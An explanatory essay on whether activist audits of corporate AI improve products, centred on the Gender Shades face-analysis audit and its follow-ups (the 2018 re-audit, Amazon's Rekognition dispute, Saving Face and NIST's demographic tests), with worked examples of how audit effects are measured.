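# Activist audits of corporate AI: do they improve products or serve companies' public image?

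## What is an activist audit, and what would count as an improvement?

In an activist audit, outsiders test a company's AI system without a contract and publish the results with the company's name, to force a change. Supporters say that naming a company gets faults fixed. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found that the three companies named in Gender Shades, an early audit of face-analysis software, all released new versions within seven months. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) concludes more generally that outside scrutiny "led to fairer AI systems". Critics say that companies absorb the criticism and come out looking better, and NYU Tandon's *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* warns that audits "can end up as toothless reputation polishers".

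This disagreement comes partly from loose use of the word "audit". *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) observes that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit more narrowly, as an independent assessment of an identified target that aims at accountability. Independent means that the auditors work separately from the engineers who built the system, though both may work for the same company. The target must be a particular system, ideally one in real use, rather than a whole technology such as face recognition. Aiming at accountability means that the auditors judge the system against a stated expectation and intend the result to have consequences. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits, used a broader definition that includes any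 empirical study of a publicly used algorithmic system for possible problematic behaviour. The definition matters when counting successes, because it makes little sense to fault a study for changing nothing if nobody behind it wanted a change.

An auditor can be independent in this sense and still be paid by the company. Birhane and colleagues therefore call an auditor internal if it has any contractual relationship with the company it audits, and external if it has none. By that definition, a commissioned audit, which the company arranges, invites or pays for, is internal even when a law requires it, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for the largest online platforms.

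The contract between a company and an auditor it hires affects what the auditor and the public see. The company can open its code, data and staff to the auditor, but the contract sets the scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reporting on third-party audits at the leading AI developers as inconsistent, and says company documents often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. Activist auditors choose their own targets and publish what they find, but they struggle to get information and have little protection if the company retaliates. Outsiders cannot easily check the claims that follow either kind of audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that without common standards it is hard to verify a claim that a product has been audited at all.

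### How a black-box test works

Most activist auditors have the same access as an ordinary customer. They run black-box tests, giving the system inputs and examining its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) contrasts this kind of access with access to a model's inner workings and with access to training data, documentation and a company's own test results.

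Suppose a company sells software that checks whether a customer's selfie matches the photo on an identity card. Campaigners open an ordinary account and test the software on 1,000 pairs of photos. Both photos in each pair show the same person, so the right answer is always "match". The pairs form a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with known right answers. Of the pairs, 900 show lighter-skinned men and 100 show darker-skinned women. The software wrongly rejects 18 of the men and 12 of the women, so its overall error is 3 percent, a figure the company could advertise. The subgroup error, the share of wrong answers for one group, is 2 percent for the men and 12 percent for the women. The error gap is the difference in subgroup error between the worst-served and best-served groups, here 10 percentage points.

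The campaigners now know whom the software fails, but not whether the cause is the training photos or the threshold for declaring a match. If the gap has closed a year later, they will not see what the company changed, and they cannot tell from the gap alone whether the women's error rate fell to 2 percent or the men's rose to 12. This benchmark also contains no impostors, so the company could lower every figure in the example by making the software less strict, which would let more strangers into other people's accounts.

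Auditing systems that personalise their results requires a more elaborate set-up. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes using "sock puppets" (computer programs that pose as users with different traits) and hiring users to carry out set searches and hand over the results. As in simpler audits, the auditor varies one input and observes the output.

### From paired testers to software

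Activists used that principle long before they applied it to software. Vecchione and colleagues recount that American civic organisations and researchers worked together in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination. No civil rights statute yet covered it, so they had to rely on persuading people with information. Some groups later met the people they had tested to go through the results.

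*Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) describes how the community audits of the 1950s used pairs of testers. Two people, one Black and one white, with matched incomes and housing needs, asked the same agent about the same kind of home, and each separately recorded how the agent treated them. If race was the only visible difference, unequal treatment pointed to race as the cause. After the Fair Housing Act of 1968, such tests served as evidence in court, and in 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran the first national study, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas.

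Later researchers used fictitious résumés instead of testers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent such résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively white names drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen language models with paired résumés of this kind in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

Users of paired testing also learned how much of a difference can be chance. An agent may have let the flat between the two visits, or be in a hurry to get home. In a small part of HUD's 2000 study, two testers of the same race visited the same agent. Turner and James report that this comparison suggested that most, if not all, of the cases in which a minority tester was treated better than a white one were random. Researchers therefore tend to subtract those cases from the cases in which the white tester was treated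 better, and to treat the remainder as the better measure of discrimination.

Academic housing studies measured a whole market, so no single landlord mattered much and the studies avoided naming their targets. Naming the target is hard to avoid in software audits. Sandvig and colleagues pointed out that an audit of search engines is in practice an audit of Google, which held as much as 98 percent of the market in some countries. They predicted that companies would organise to oppose such audits.

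### Five levels of change

When somebody says that a company improved after an audit, the change may lie at any of five levels.

1. What the company says. In 2020 Facebook received a critical report from a civil rights audit that it had commissioned under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. As the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* recounts, its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, called the findings "the beginning of the journey, not the end" and promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, though not all of them.
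2. Its internal procedures. Facebook also undertook to hire a senior official for civil rights.
3. The measured performance of the product. The companies named in Gender Shades made fewer errors when Raji and Buolamwini ran the same benchmark again.
4. What happens to the people affected. After a challenge by Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, England's exam regulator Ofqual dropped the algorithm that had set pupils' A-level grades, and the pupils received new grades.
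5. Who may use the product for what. Foxglove's work also led the UK Home Office to stop sorting visa applications with an algorithm.

Birhane and colleagues list both of Foxglove's cases, which concern public bodies, among the clearest effects they found. In a corporate case, Twitter restricted its use of image-cropping software. It stopped automatically cropping most image previews after outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that the software favoured white faces.

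A change at one level is weak evidence of a change at the next. Sandberg's promise did not commit Facebook to any specific action. Procedures may never affect engineers' work. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) cites studies of AI companies and start-ups in which people acknowledged the importance of ethics but did not work it into their systems. Paperwork can also make a company's practices look better than they are. The German Marshall Fund cites a privacy assessment that suggested Google had complied perfectly during a period in which the company lost several court rulings over its services.

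Improving a product changes only one step in a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues call this the "thin slice" problem. They cite an analysis of more than 100 audit studies of hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants through to a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. Even if a program produces a fair shortlist, a manager can still discriminate at the interview. Audits cannot test some steps at all. Housing tests, for example, stop before the final transaction because testers cannot legally put false information in a loan application, as HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) explains.

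The housing studies show that one measure of discrimination can improve while discrimination continues in another form. In 1977, agents commonly told Black homeseekers that nothing was available. By 2012, minority homeseekers were generally as likely as white ones to get an appointment and hear about at least one home, but agents told them about fewer homes and showed them fewer. An auditor who counted only appointments would have wrongly concluded that discrimination had ended.

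Whether a product should be allowed is a separate question from whether it is fair. Face-matching software can become equally accurate for everyone and still serve a purpose that the people it identifies would reject. A product can also be withdrawn without being improved. The Home Office gave up its visa algorithm, but nobody had made it fairer.

Critics call it ethics washing when a company talks about ethics or makes a show of it to gain trust or avoid regulation, without acting accordingly. They call it audit washing when a company presents a weak or narrow audit as proof that its product is sound.

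### Did the audit cause the change?

Suppose the campaigners test the identity software again after a year and find that its error for darker-skinned women has fallen from 12 to 5 percent. It is tempting to credit the audit with all seven points. But companies release new versions all the time, and better data and methods spread through an industry whether or not anyone complains. The campaigners need to know what happened to a similar product that nobody named. If a rival's error fell from 11 to 6 percent over the same year, five of the seven points look like general progress, and two are left for the audit to explain:

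(12 − 5) − (11 − 6) = 2 percentage points.

Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences. It assumes that the two products would have changed by the same amount without the audit. That assumption may be wrong. The rival may have read the audit and fixed its own product for fear of being next, in which case the two-point estimate is too low. The estimate could also be too high if the campaigners picked their target because it was unusually bad and had the most room to improve.

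Real comparisons are usually weaker than this. Raji and Buolamwini compared the companies named in the audit with two unnamed ones, which did worse, but they had no pre-audit figures for those two. According to an introduction to their work in Communications of the ACM, the study "does not prove" that the audit caused the companies' response.

Comparing tasks within one company avoids some of these difficulties. If its software does well on the task that auditors tested in public but lags on similar tasks they did not test, general progress is a less likely explanation, though the tested task may simply be easier. *Saving Face* (2020) reports this pattern for Amazon and Microsoft, whose gaps were smallest in gender classification, the task on which both had faced public audits. The finding supports both sides of the dispute, because it makes it more likely that the audits had an effect and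 that the effect was narrow.

The résumé test by Gao and colleagues suggests how large an industry-wide shift can be. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose applicants with white-sounding names for a callback 2.12 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with Black-sounding names. None of the thirteen later models, from eight makers, significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points. A campaigner who had publicly named OpenAI over this gap in 2023 and then tested its GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, would have found the gap slightly reversed and could have taken credit for a change that appeared across the industry. However, the test included only one model from 2023, so it cannot show whether other makers' models had a similar gap then. It also cannot rule out that years of published audits had influenced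 all the makers.

How auditors ask the question can also change the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who gave models hiring, lending and medical-triage cases that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but the choice between rating applicants and ranking them had effects about as large as the demographic ones. If auditors change their method between the first test and the second, a difference in results may therefore come from the new method.

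Waiting for slower effects makes their cause harder to isolate, because more will have changed in the meantime. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022 and found that the effects of an academic audit are rarely obvious when it is published and emerge gradually. They counted even press coverage of an overlooked harm as an impact, and still judged concrete consequences to be fairly uncommon.

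## Did the companies named in Gender Shades repair their products?

All three products tested in Gender Shades in 2017 made fewer errors when researchers tested them again on the same photographs in 2018. This is an unusually good record of what happened after an audit, but it is harder to establish how much of the improvement the audit caused.

The audit grew out of an art project. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had built an installation that used a commercial face-analysis program to track people's head movements. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that the program worked so unreliably on darker-skinned users that a lighter-skinned member of her team had to demonstrate it in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then tested several commercial programs on photos of herself. Some found no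 face, and the rest got her gender wrong. She set out to learn whether the problem was specific to her features or more general.

### The benchmark and the first results

The existing benchmarks were poorly suited to that question. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4 percent of the first, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse, so a program could have misclassified all of them and still scored above 95 percent.

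The two researchers therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the new set.

Gender Shades labelled the portraits by skin type instead of race, because skin colour varies widely within racial categories and those categories differ between countries. The labels came from the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types when judging the risk of skin cancer. A dermatologist decided the final label for each portrait. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, so that a label off by one type would affect the results less. The scale is too coarse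 to suit this purpose well, since three of its six types can describe people seen as white.

Gender Shades tested gender classification, in which software labels a face in a photo "male" or "female". Guessing would give the right answer about half the time. Face recognition is a different task, in which software compares faces to check whether they belong to the same person. The products offered only two gender labels, so the test also used two and did not address transgender identities.

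The researchers chose Microsoft and IBM for their market share and large investments in AI. They added Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tend to do better on faces from their own populations. All three companies sold their classifiers to software developers to build into products, and the researchers used them as a developer would. Timnit Gebru did this work as a graduate student at Stanford but had moved to Microsoft's research arm by the time it was published.

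The tests took place in April and May 2017 and gave these error rates, in percent:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for between 61 and 72 percent of the errors. For women with the darkest skin type, two of the products were wrong more than 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Skin colour alone does not explain the pattern, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

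The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits separately. These were of comparable resolution to the European ones and showed 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. The pattern held, with Microsoft's software misclassifying 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody in the other three groups. The researchers concluded that photo quality did not fully account for the gap, but left open whether the software was reacting to skin colour itself or to face shapes and styles of dress and hair that were rare in its training data.

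### Private notice, then names

Security researchers who discover a hole in a program commonly warn its maker in private, allow time for a fix and then publish. They call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Raji and Buolamwini proposed a counterpart for biased software, coordinated bias disclosure, and described how Gender Shades had followed its steps:

1. In spring 2017 the researchers documented the errors of each product.
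2. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper, without the company names, to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. The project's own web page, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, gives the date as 22 December.
3. The companies had about seven weeks to respond before publication. IBM sent test results for a version it was about to release. Microsoft replied that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. Megvii had not answered by 6 February.
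4. On 9 February 2018 the New York Times reported the findings and named the companies. The researchers released the paper with the names in it, together with a video and a website, and presented it at a conference on 24 February.
5. They published the companies' replies alongside their own findings, including IBM's results for its new version.

IBM released a new version 66 days after 19 December, one day before the conference presentation. Microsoft released one 189 days after 19 December, and Megvii followed a day later.

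Raji and Buolamwini think it mattered that the audit named several rivals at once. The public cannot put pressure on companies it cannot identify, and competitors have no reason to react when an audit covers only one company. If one of several named companies repairs its product, the others risk looking worse. Microsoft and Megvii released their new versions a day apart, which fits this account but could be a coincidence.

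When Microsoft announced its new version in June 2018, it said it had expanded and revised its training and testing data, begun collecting more data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said IBM's new model used half a million images with a balanced mix of types and a different underlying neural network. The auditors could not tell which of these changes accounted for the improvement.

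IBM later released a set of a million face images for measuring diversity. It said its exchanges with Buolamwini had helped inform that work, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In *Actionable Auditing, Revisited* (2022), an updated version of their study, Raji and Buolamwini objected that the people who had uploaded the images could not have consented to this use. A company's response to an audit about accuracy can thus raise a new complaint about privacy.

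### The re-audit of August 2018

On 21 August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then at the University of Toronto, ran the same portraits through the three products again. They also tested two products that Gender Shades had not named. They added Amazon's Rekognition because Amazon was promoting it to police forces. The other product came from Kairos, a small face recognition company that had commented publicly on the first audit.

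| Product | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 (%) | Same, 2018 (%) | Error gap, 2017 (points) | Error gap, 2018 (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | 20.8 | 1.52 | 93% |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 33.7 | 3.6 | 89% |
| IBM | 34.7 | 16.97 | 34.4 | 16.71 | 51% |
| Kairos | unknown | 22.5 | unknown | 22.5 | unknown |
| Amazon | unknown | 31.37 | unknown | 31.37 | unknown |

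Microsoft and Megvii had nearly stopped misclassifying darker-skinned women on this benchmark. IBM had halved its error rate for them but still misclassified about one in six. All three products were still least accurate for darker-skinned women.

In their published summary, Raji and Buolamwini report that error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percent, but these figures are percentage points. IBM's rate fell by 17.7 points, from 34.7 percent to 16.97 percent. A reader who took 17.7 percent as a proportional cut would think IBM's rate was still about 29 percent.

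The improvements are too large to be due to chance in which portraits were in the set. The benchmark contained about 270 darker-skinned women, so misclassifying one of them adds roughly 0.4 percentage points to the group's error rate. Microsoft's 1.52 percent amounts to about four women, and a difference of a point or two between companies would mean little. A fall of 17 points or more means that the software correctly classified dozens of women it had previously misclassified. The gaps narrowed because the software improved for the worst-served group, while error for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly.

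The error formula has a weakness, because the auditors left out any portrait in which a product found no face. This is a little surprising, since the project began when software failed to find Buolamwini's face. If software receives 100 portraits of darker-skinned women, finds a face in 80 and gets the gender wrong in 8, its error is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent, although 28 of the women did not get a correct answer. If a new version applied a stricter test for faces and skipped those 8 too, its reported error would fall to zero, but it would still be right about only the same 72 women. There is no evidence that any of the companies did this, but the error rates alone cannot rule it out.

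The companies may have tuned their products to this particular set of portraits. According to Raji and Buolamwini, nobody had shared the benchmark publicly or with any company before the re-audit. But the portraits came from public parliamentary websites, and Gender Shades explained how to rebuild the set. IBM tested its new version on a replica. The researchers acknowledged that a product that did well on the benchmark might do worse on other faces, and recommended testing on a different set with a similar mix of people. Even without deliberate tuning, formal portraits in which people face the camera in good light are easier to classify than most photographs a customer would submit.

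### How much of the improvement came from the audit?

Raji and Buolamwini take the named companies' lead over Amazon and Kairos as evidence that the audit worked. But without 2017 figures for those two, the lead doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the audit. If Amazon's error for darker-skinned women had been 49 percent then, barely better than guessing, it would have fallen by almost 18 points without any audit, as much as IBM's did, and the comparison would give no reason to attribute IBM's improvement to the audit. If Amazon's error had instead been 31 percent all along, the comparison would support attributing all of IBM's 17.7-point improvement to the audit. The researchers say that they can draw no conclusion about how fast the unnamed products were improving.

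Kairos is also a doubtful example of a company unaffected by the audit. Its founder responded to Gender Shades in an opinion piece, and in October 2018 the company released a new algorithm, two months too late for the re-audit to measure. Biometric Update reports that Kairos's chief executive, Melissa Doval, described the new version as inspired by the research. The named companies received private notice of the findings in December 2017, while Kairos presumably learned of them when they became public in February. Some of the difference between Kairos and the named companies may therefore reflect Kairos's later start or smaller resources rather than the effect of being named.

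The dates also make the audit's effect harder to judge. The new versions appeared within seven months of the private notice, but the re-audit compares measurements taken about fifteen months apart, and for roughly the first half of that time the companies had not seen the original audit's results. In the reply that MIT Media Lab published in February 2018, IBM said it had spent the previous nine months improving the accuracy of its new service, which puts the start of the work at about May 2017, before it saw the results. Puri said the new model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", but added that IBM had made a point of addressing Buolamwini's questions and testing on her benchmark. The audit probably did not prompt IBM to begin the work, but it may have influenced what IBM checked before release and perhaps when it released the product.

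Microsoft's case is stronger. It too said in February 2018 that it had already taken steps, without saying when. But when it announced the new version in June, it described the update as a response to recent concerns about the same fault the audit had found, and it directed readers to the Gender Shades project. Microsoft claimed that it had reduced error rates for darker-skinned men and women by up to a factor of twenty. The re-audit found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by a factor of about fourteen, which makes the company's claim credible.

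Megvii's Face++ improved the most in percentage points, but the company's reasons for improving it are the least documented. Raji and Buolamwini found no sign that Megvii had engaged with the audit, though they looked only at English-language sources and could have missed statements made in China. Megvii may have acted on the findings without saying so, or it may have been about to release a better product anyway.

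Buolamwini and Gebru chose the companies mainly for their market position and because they had a public gender classifier. They did so before they knew the error rates, so they weren't selecting companies for unusually poor performance. Most of the improvement came in the group for which the audit had found the worst performance, as one would expect if the companies were responding to it, though that group also had the most room to improve. The audit likely changed what at least Microsoft worked on, and probably what IBM tested, but the evidence does not support an estimate of how many percentage points of the improvement it caused.

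### Why IBM reported 3.46 percent

IBM reported that its new version misclassified 3.46 percent of darker-skinned women on its replica of the benchmark. The re-audit found 16.97 percent, almost five times that rate. Much of the difference probably comes from how each side treated uncertain answers.

IBM's software returned a confidence score with each answer. The auditors accepted whichever gender had the higher score, even if that score was low. IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99 percent. Suppose the software classifies 100 women, getting 2 wrong among the 60 answers above that threshold and 15 wrong among the other 40. The error rate is 17 percent (17 of 100) by the auditors' method and 3.3 percent (2 of 60) by IBM's. Both calculations are correct, but IBM's leaves out 40 women, including 15 of the 17 the software misclassified.

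IBM's method can be reasonable for customers who discard uncertain answers and have another way to handle those cases, but it is misleading for those who use every answer. It may also hide unequal treatment, because the share of people who get a usable answer can differ between groups. Buolamwini and Gebru found that the confidence scores from IBM's 2017 version were close to 1 for lighter-skinned men and women but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99 percent threshold on that version would have excluded more darker-skinned women than members of any other group. To judge the newer version fairly, a reader would need to know both the error rate above the threshold and the number of people in each group who fell below it.

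The apparent size of the repair also depended on the method of measurement. IBM had promised an almost tenfold improvement on darker-skinned women, according to a press report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New study reveals racial bias in facial recognition software*. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent, about a tenth of the 34.7 percent in the first audit. But the error rate had only halved when measured the same way both times.

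### Amazon's dispute with the auditors

Confidence thresholds were also central to Amazon's defence of Rekognition, which began with a different audit. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, used Rekognition to compare photos of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 public arrest photos. The audit tested face recognition, looking for false matches between different people. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the test cost $12.33 and used Amazon's default settings. Nearly 40 percent of the 28 false matches, or about eleven, were people of colour, who made up 20 percent of Congress. An even spread would have produced five or six. The numbers are small, but the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

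Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. By default, Rekognition reported a match when its confidence was at least 80 percent. An Amazon spokesperson called this acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but said the company guided police customers to use at least 95 percent, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). A day after that statement, Amazon recommended 99 percent. It also said it had rerun the test on a larger set of photos and that the false identification rate had dropped to zero.

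The objection has technical merit, since a stricter threshold reduces false matches. But it also makes the software miss more true matches, which gives a police force a reason to loosen it. Amazon's advice had not always been so strict. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* points to a June 2017 blog post that Amazon wrote with an Oregon county. The post showed readers how to search arrest photos with Rekognition, using a threshold of 85 percent. The audit thus led Amazon to give stricter public advice, but customers could still choose their own threshold.

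The second dispute began in January 2019, when Raji and Buolamwini published the results of their re-audit. A day later, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the paper misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main objections were that the researchers had tested an outdated version of Rekognition, had not said what confidence threshold they used, had reached results that Amazon could not reproduce, and had used gender classification to draw conclusions about face recognition.

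Wood was right that Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the test. The update does not invalidate the August result, because customers were using the older version at the time, but the published figure may have been out of date by the time people read it. The later *Saving Face* results for Amazon suggest that the company had repaired the fault it disputed. It is unclear how far the audit prompted that repair.

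The objection about thresholds is weaker. Amazon recommended a 99 percent threshold for police use of face recognition, but the re-audit tested gender classification and accepted the more likely of two labels, as a customer sorting a photo library might well do. Still, the dispute over IBM's figures shows how much the threshold can matter, and Raji and Buolamwini agreed that future audits should consider it.

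Amazon said it could not reproduce the result in its own test of more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups, which found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. But this test used the November version, so it could not show that the August result was mistaken. It also grouped people by ethnicity, which Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided because a category such as "African American" includes people with a wide range of skin colours, and good results on those with lighter skin can hide failures on the others. Amazon's post did not include error rates for each group. The company also said that a separate face recognition test at 99 percent confidence produced no false matches, but it did not say how many true matches the software missed at that setting.

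The two sides also disagreed about outside testing. Buolamwini urged Amazon to submit its models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs standard tests of face recognition. Wood said that Rekognition relied on Amazon's own computing systems and could not be downloaded for testing elsewhere, but that the company would welcome working with NIST on a suitable test. He complained that the researchers had not accepted Amazon's offers to collaborate.

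The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported Wood's last objection, that gender classification is a different task from face recognition. Its *Note to Press* (2019) called the two "as different as apple trees and apple sauce". An error rate of 31 percent in guessing gender does not mean that police searches would identify the wrong person 31 percent of the time. Buolamwini answered that a company whose software shows bias on one task has reason to check the others. In a post quoted by Inquirer's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*, she doubted that Amazon's other face products were free of bias. She also argued, in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (2019), that the technology could be abused however accurate it became.

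In April 2019, about two dozen AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, supported her in an open letter calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. According to VentureBeat, they argued that face recognition and face analysis are closely related, and that developers can use face recognition data to train face analysis software. Bias in one is therefore a reason for concern about the other and a good reason to test both, but it cannot replace those tests. Gender Shades had covered only gender classification and had called for similar studies of how well software detects and matches faces.

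## Did the repairs reach beyond what had been tested?

In *Saving Face*, a broader test from October 2019, Raji, Buolamwini, Gebru and three colleagues tried commercial face software on five tasks: classifying gender, estimating age, naming a celebrity, recognising a smile and finding the face in the picture. They tested software from Microsoft, named in Gender Shades; Amazon, named in the re-audit; and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. Microsoft and Amazon had both released new versions after public criticism of their gender classification. If those versions handled darker-skinned women's faces better in general, the other four tasks should have improved too.

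### Five tasks, one of them audited

The benchmark consisted of 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 in each of four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Each celebrity was smiling in ten pictures and not smiling in ten, which gave 400 pictures per group. An age estimate counted as right if it fell within eight years of the true age. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

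| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Celebrity's name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft's gender gap was one photograph out of 400. Clarifai's was similar to the gaps Gender Shades found in 2017. But on age, Microsoft and Amazon each did about 29 points worse for darker-skinned women than for their best-served group. The researchers suggested that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public.

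That reading is plausible, but the age results are weaker evidence for it than they look, because *Saving Face* has no earlier age figures for these products. Microsoft's gap might have been 40 points in 2017 and shrunk to 29 as a side effect of the gender repair. The test shows that a large fault remained in October 2019, but not whether the repair had reduced it.

Age may also be harder to classify than gender. Microsoft's software classified gender correctly 99.94 percent of the time, which leaves almost no room for a gap, but got only 74 percent of ages right. Difficulty alone does not produce a wide gap, though, since Clarifai's software got only 55 percent of ages right and had a much narrower gap than Microsoft's.

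Clarifai had a narrower gap than Microsoft, but it does not appear to have served darker-skinned women better. Microsoft's software estimated their ages correctly about 54 percent of the time, and Clarifai's about 50 percent. These are rough figures, calculated from the published averages by assuming equal numbers of pictures in each group. Microsoft's gap was wider because it did far better for lighter-skinned people, while Clarifai did badly for everyone.

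The test set was smaller than the number of pictures suggests, because each group had only 20 people. One actor whose age the software always misjudges adds five percentage points to a group's error. The groups also differed in age, averaging 32 for lighter-skinned women, 37 for darker-skinned women, 39 for lighter-skinned men and 41 for darker-skinned men. If software judges younger faces more easily, this could have widened Microsoft's gap, because its software did best on lighter-skinned women, the youngest group. Age is a less likely explanation for Amazon's gap, because its software did best on lighter-skinned men, who were on average slightly older than the darker-skinned women.

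The other tasks did not all follow this pattern. Microsoft's and Amazon's software recognised smiles least well on lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's software was worse at finding faces than its two competitors' software, and worst at finding those of darker-skinned men. Four of the six researchers worked at Google, which competes with Microsoft and Amazon and was not tested, but the team released its code and full results for others to check.

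### New photographs of the same task

Microsoft's software also made almost no gender errors on pictures of celebrities, so the improvement extended to at least a second set of faces. This reduces the doubt, left open by the re-audit, that Microsoft had merely tuned its software to portraits of members of parliament, a problem engineers call overfitting.

Results for celebrities may not hold for ordinary customers, however. All three companies sold software that named famous people, and their engineers may have trained it on pictures of the same celebrities. Clarifai's poor gender results suggest that such training did not prevent errors, but the companies' lists of celebrities differed. Among the names the researchers could match to an ethnicity, 21 percent of Microsoft's and 8 percent of Clarifai's were Black.

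The new benchmark will not stay useful for long. The researchers built it from a public collection of film celebrities' pictures, which any company can add to its training data, and they expected products to overfit to it eventually. Keeping the pictures secret would slow this but would also make it harder for a company or a rival researcher to check the auditors' work.

A company can also concentrate on the groups that auditors compare. *Saving Face* notes that a product could perform equally well across genders and ethnicities and still perform badly on older people. It also cites transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because face software had locked them out of their accounts. Gender Shades tested only gender classification, so it could not have caught this kind of fault.

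NIST now runs separate public tests of age estimation. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that Innovatrics, a face-analysis company, cut its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. Cognitec, a German competitor, reduced its error for East African women. Both improvements are consistent with companies working on what someone measures, but general progress could also have produced them.

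### What NIST found in face matching

Amazon and its defenders had objected that errors in gender classification were little evidence of errors in face recognition. In December 2019 NIST published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms, covering most of the industry. It found that false matches between different people were often 10 to more than 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. Rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. Buolamwini's suspicion that bias extended beyond gender classification was right for the industry as a whole, though not for every product.

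NIST also tested searches of one face against many, using 1.6 million US arrest photographs. Black women had higher rates of false positives, which NIST considered especially important because such errors can lead to false accusations. But according to the announcement reproduced in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019), some algorithms did not show this disparity, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate.

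The Security Industry Association, in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, replied that large ratios can make low error rates look alarming. If software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million in one group and one in 10,000 in another, the second rate is 100 times the first, but the software is still right about at least 99.99 percent of these pairs in both groups. The difference may hardly matter for unlocking a phone.

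It matters a great deal in a search. If the software compares a face with 10,000 photographs of other people from the same group, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)^10,000,

where p is the error rate for a single pair. That gives about 1 percent for the first group and 63 percent for the second. The formula assumes that the software makes each comparison separately. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some search algorithms work differently and need their own tests, but it also expects disparities to grow in searches that do work this way.

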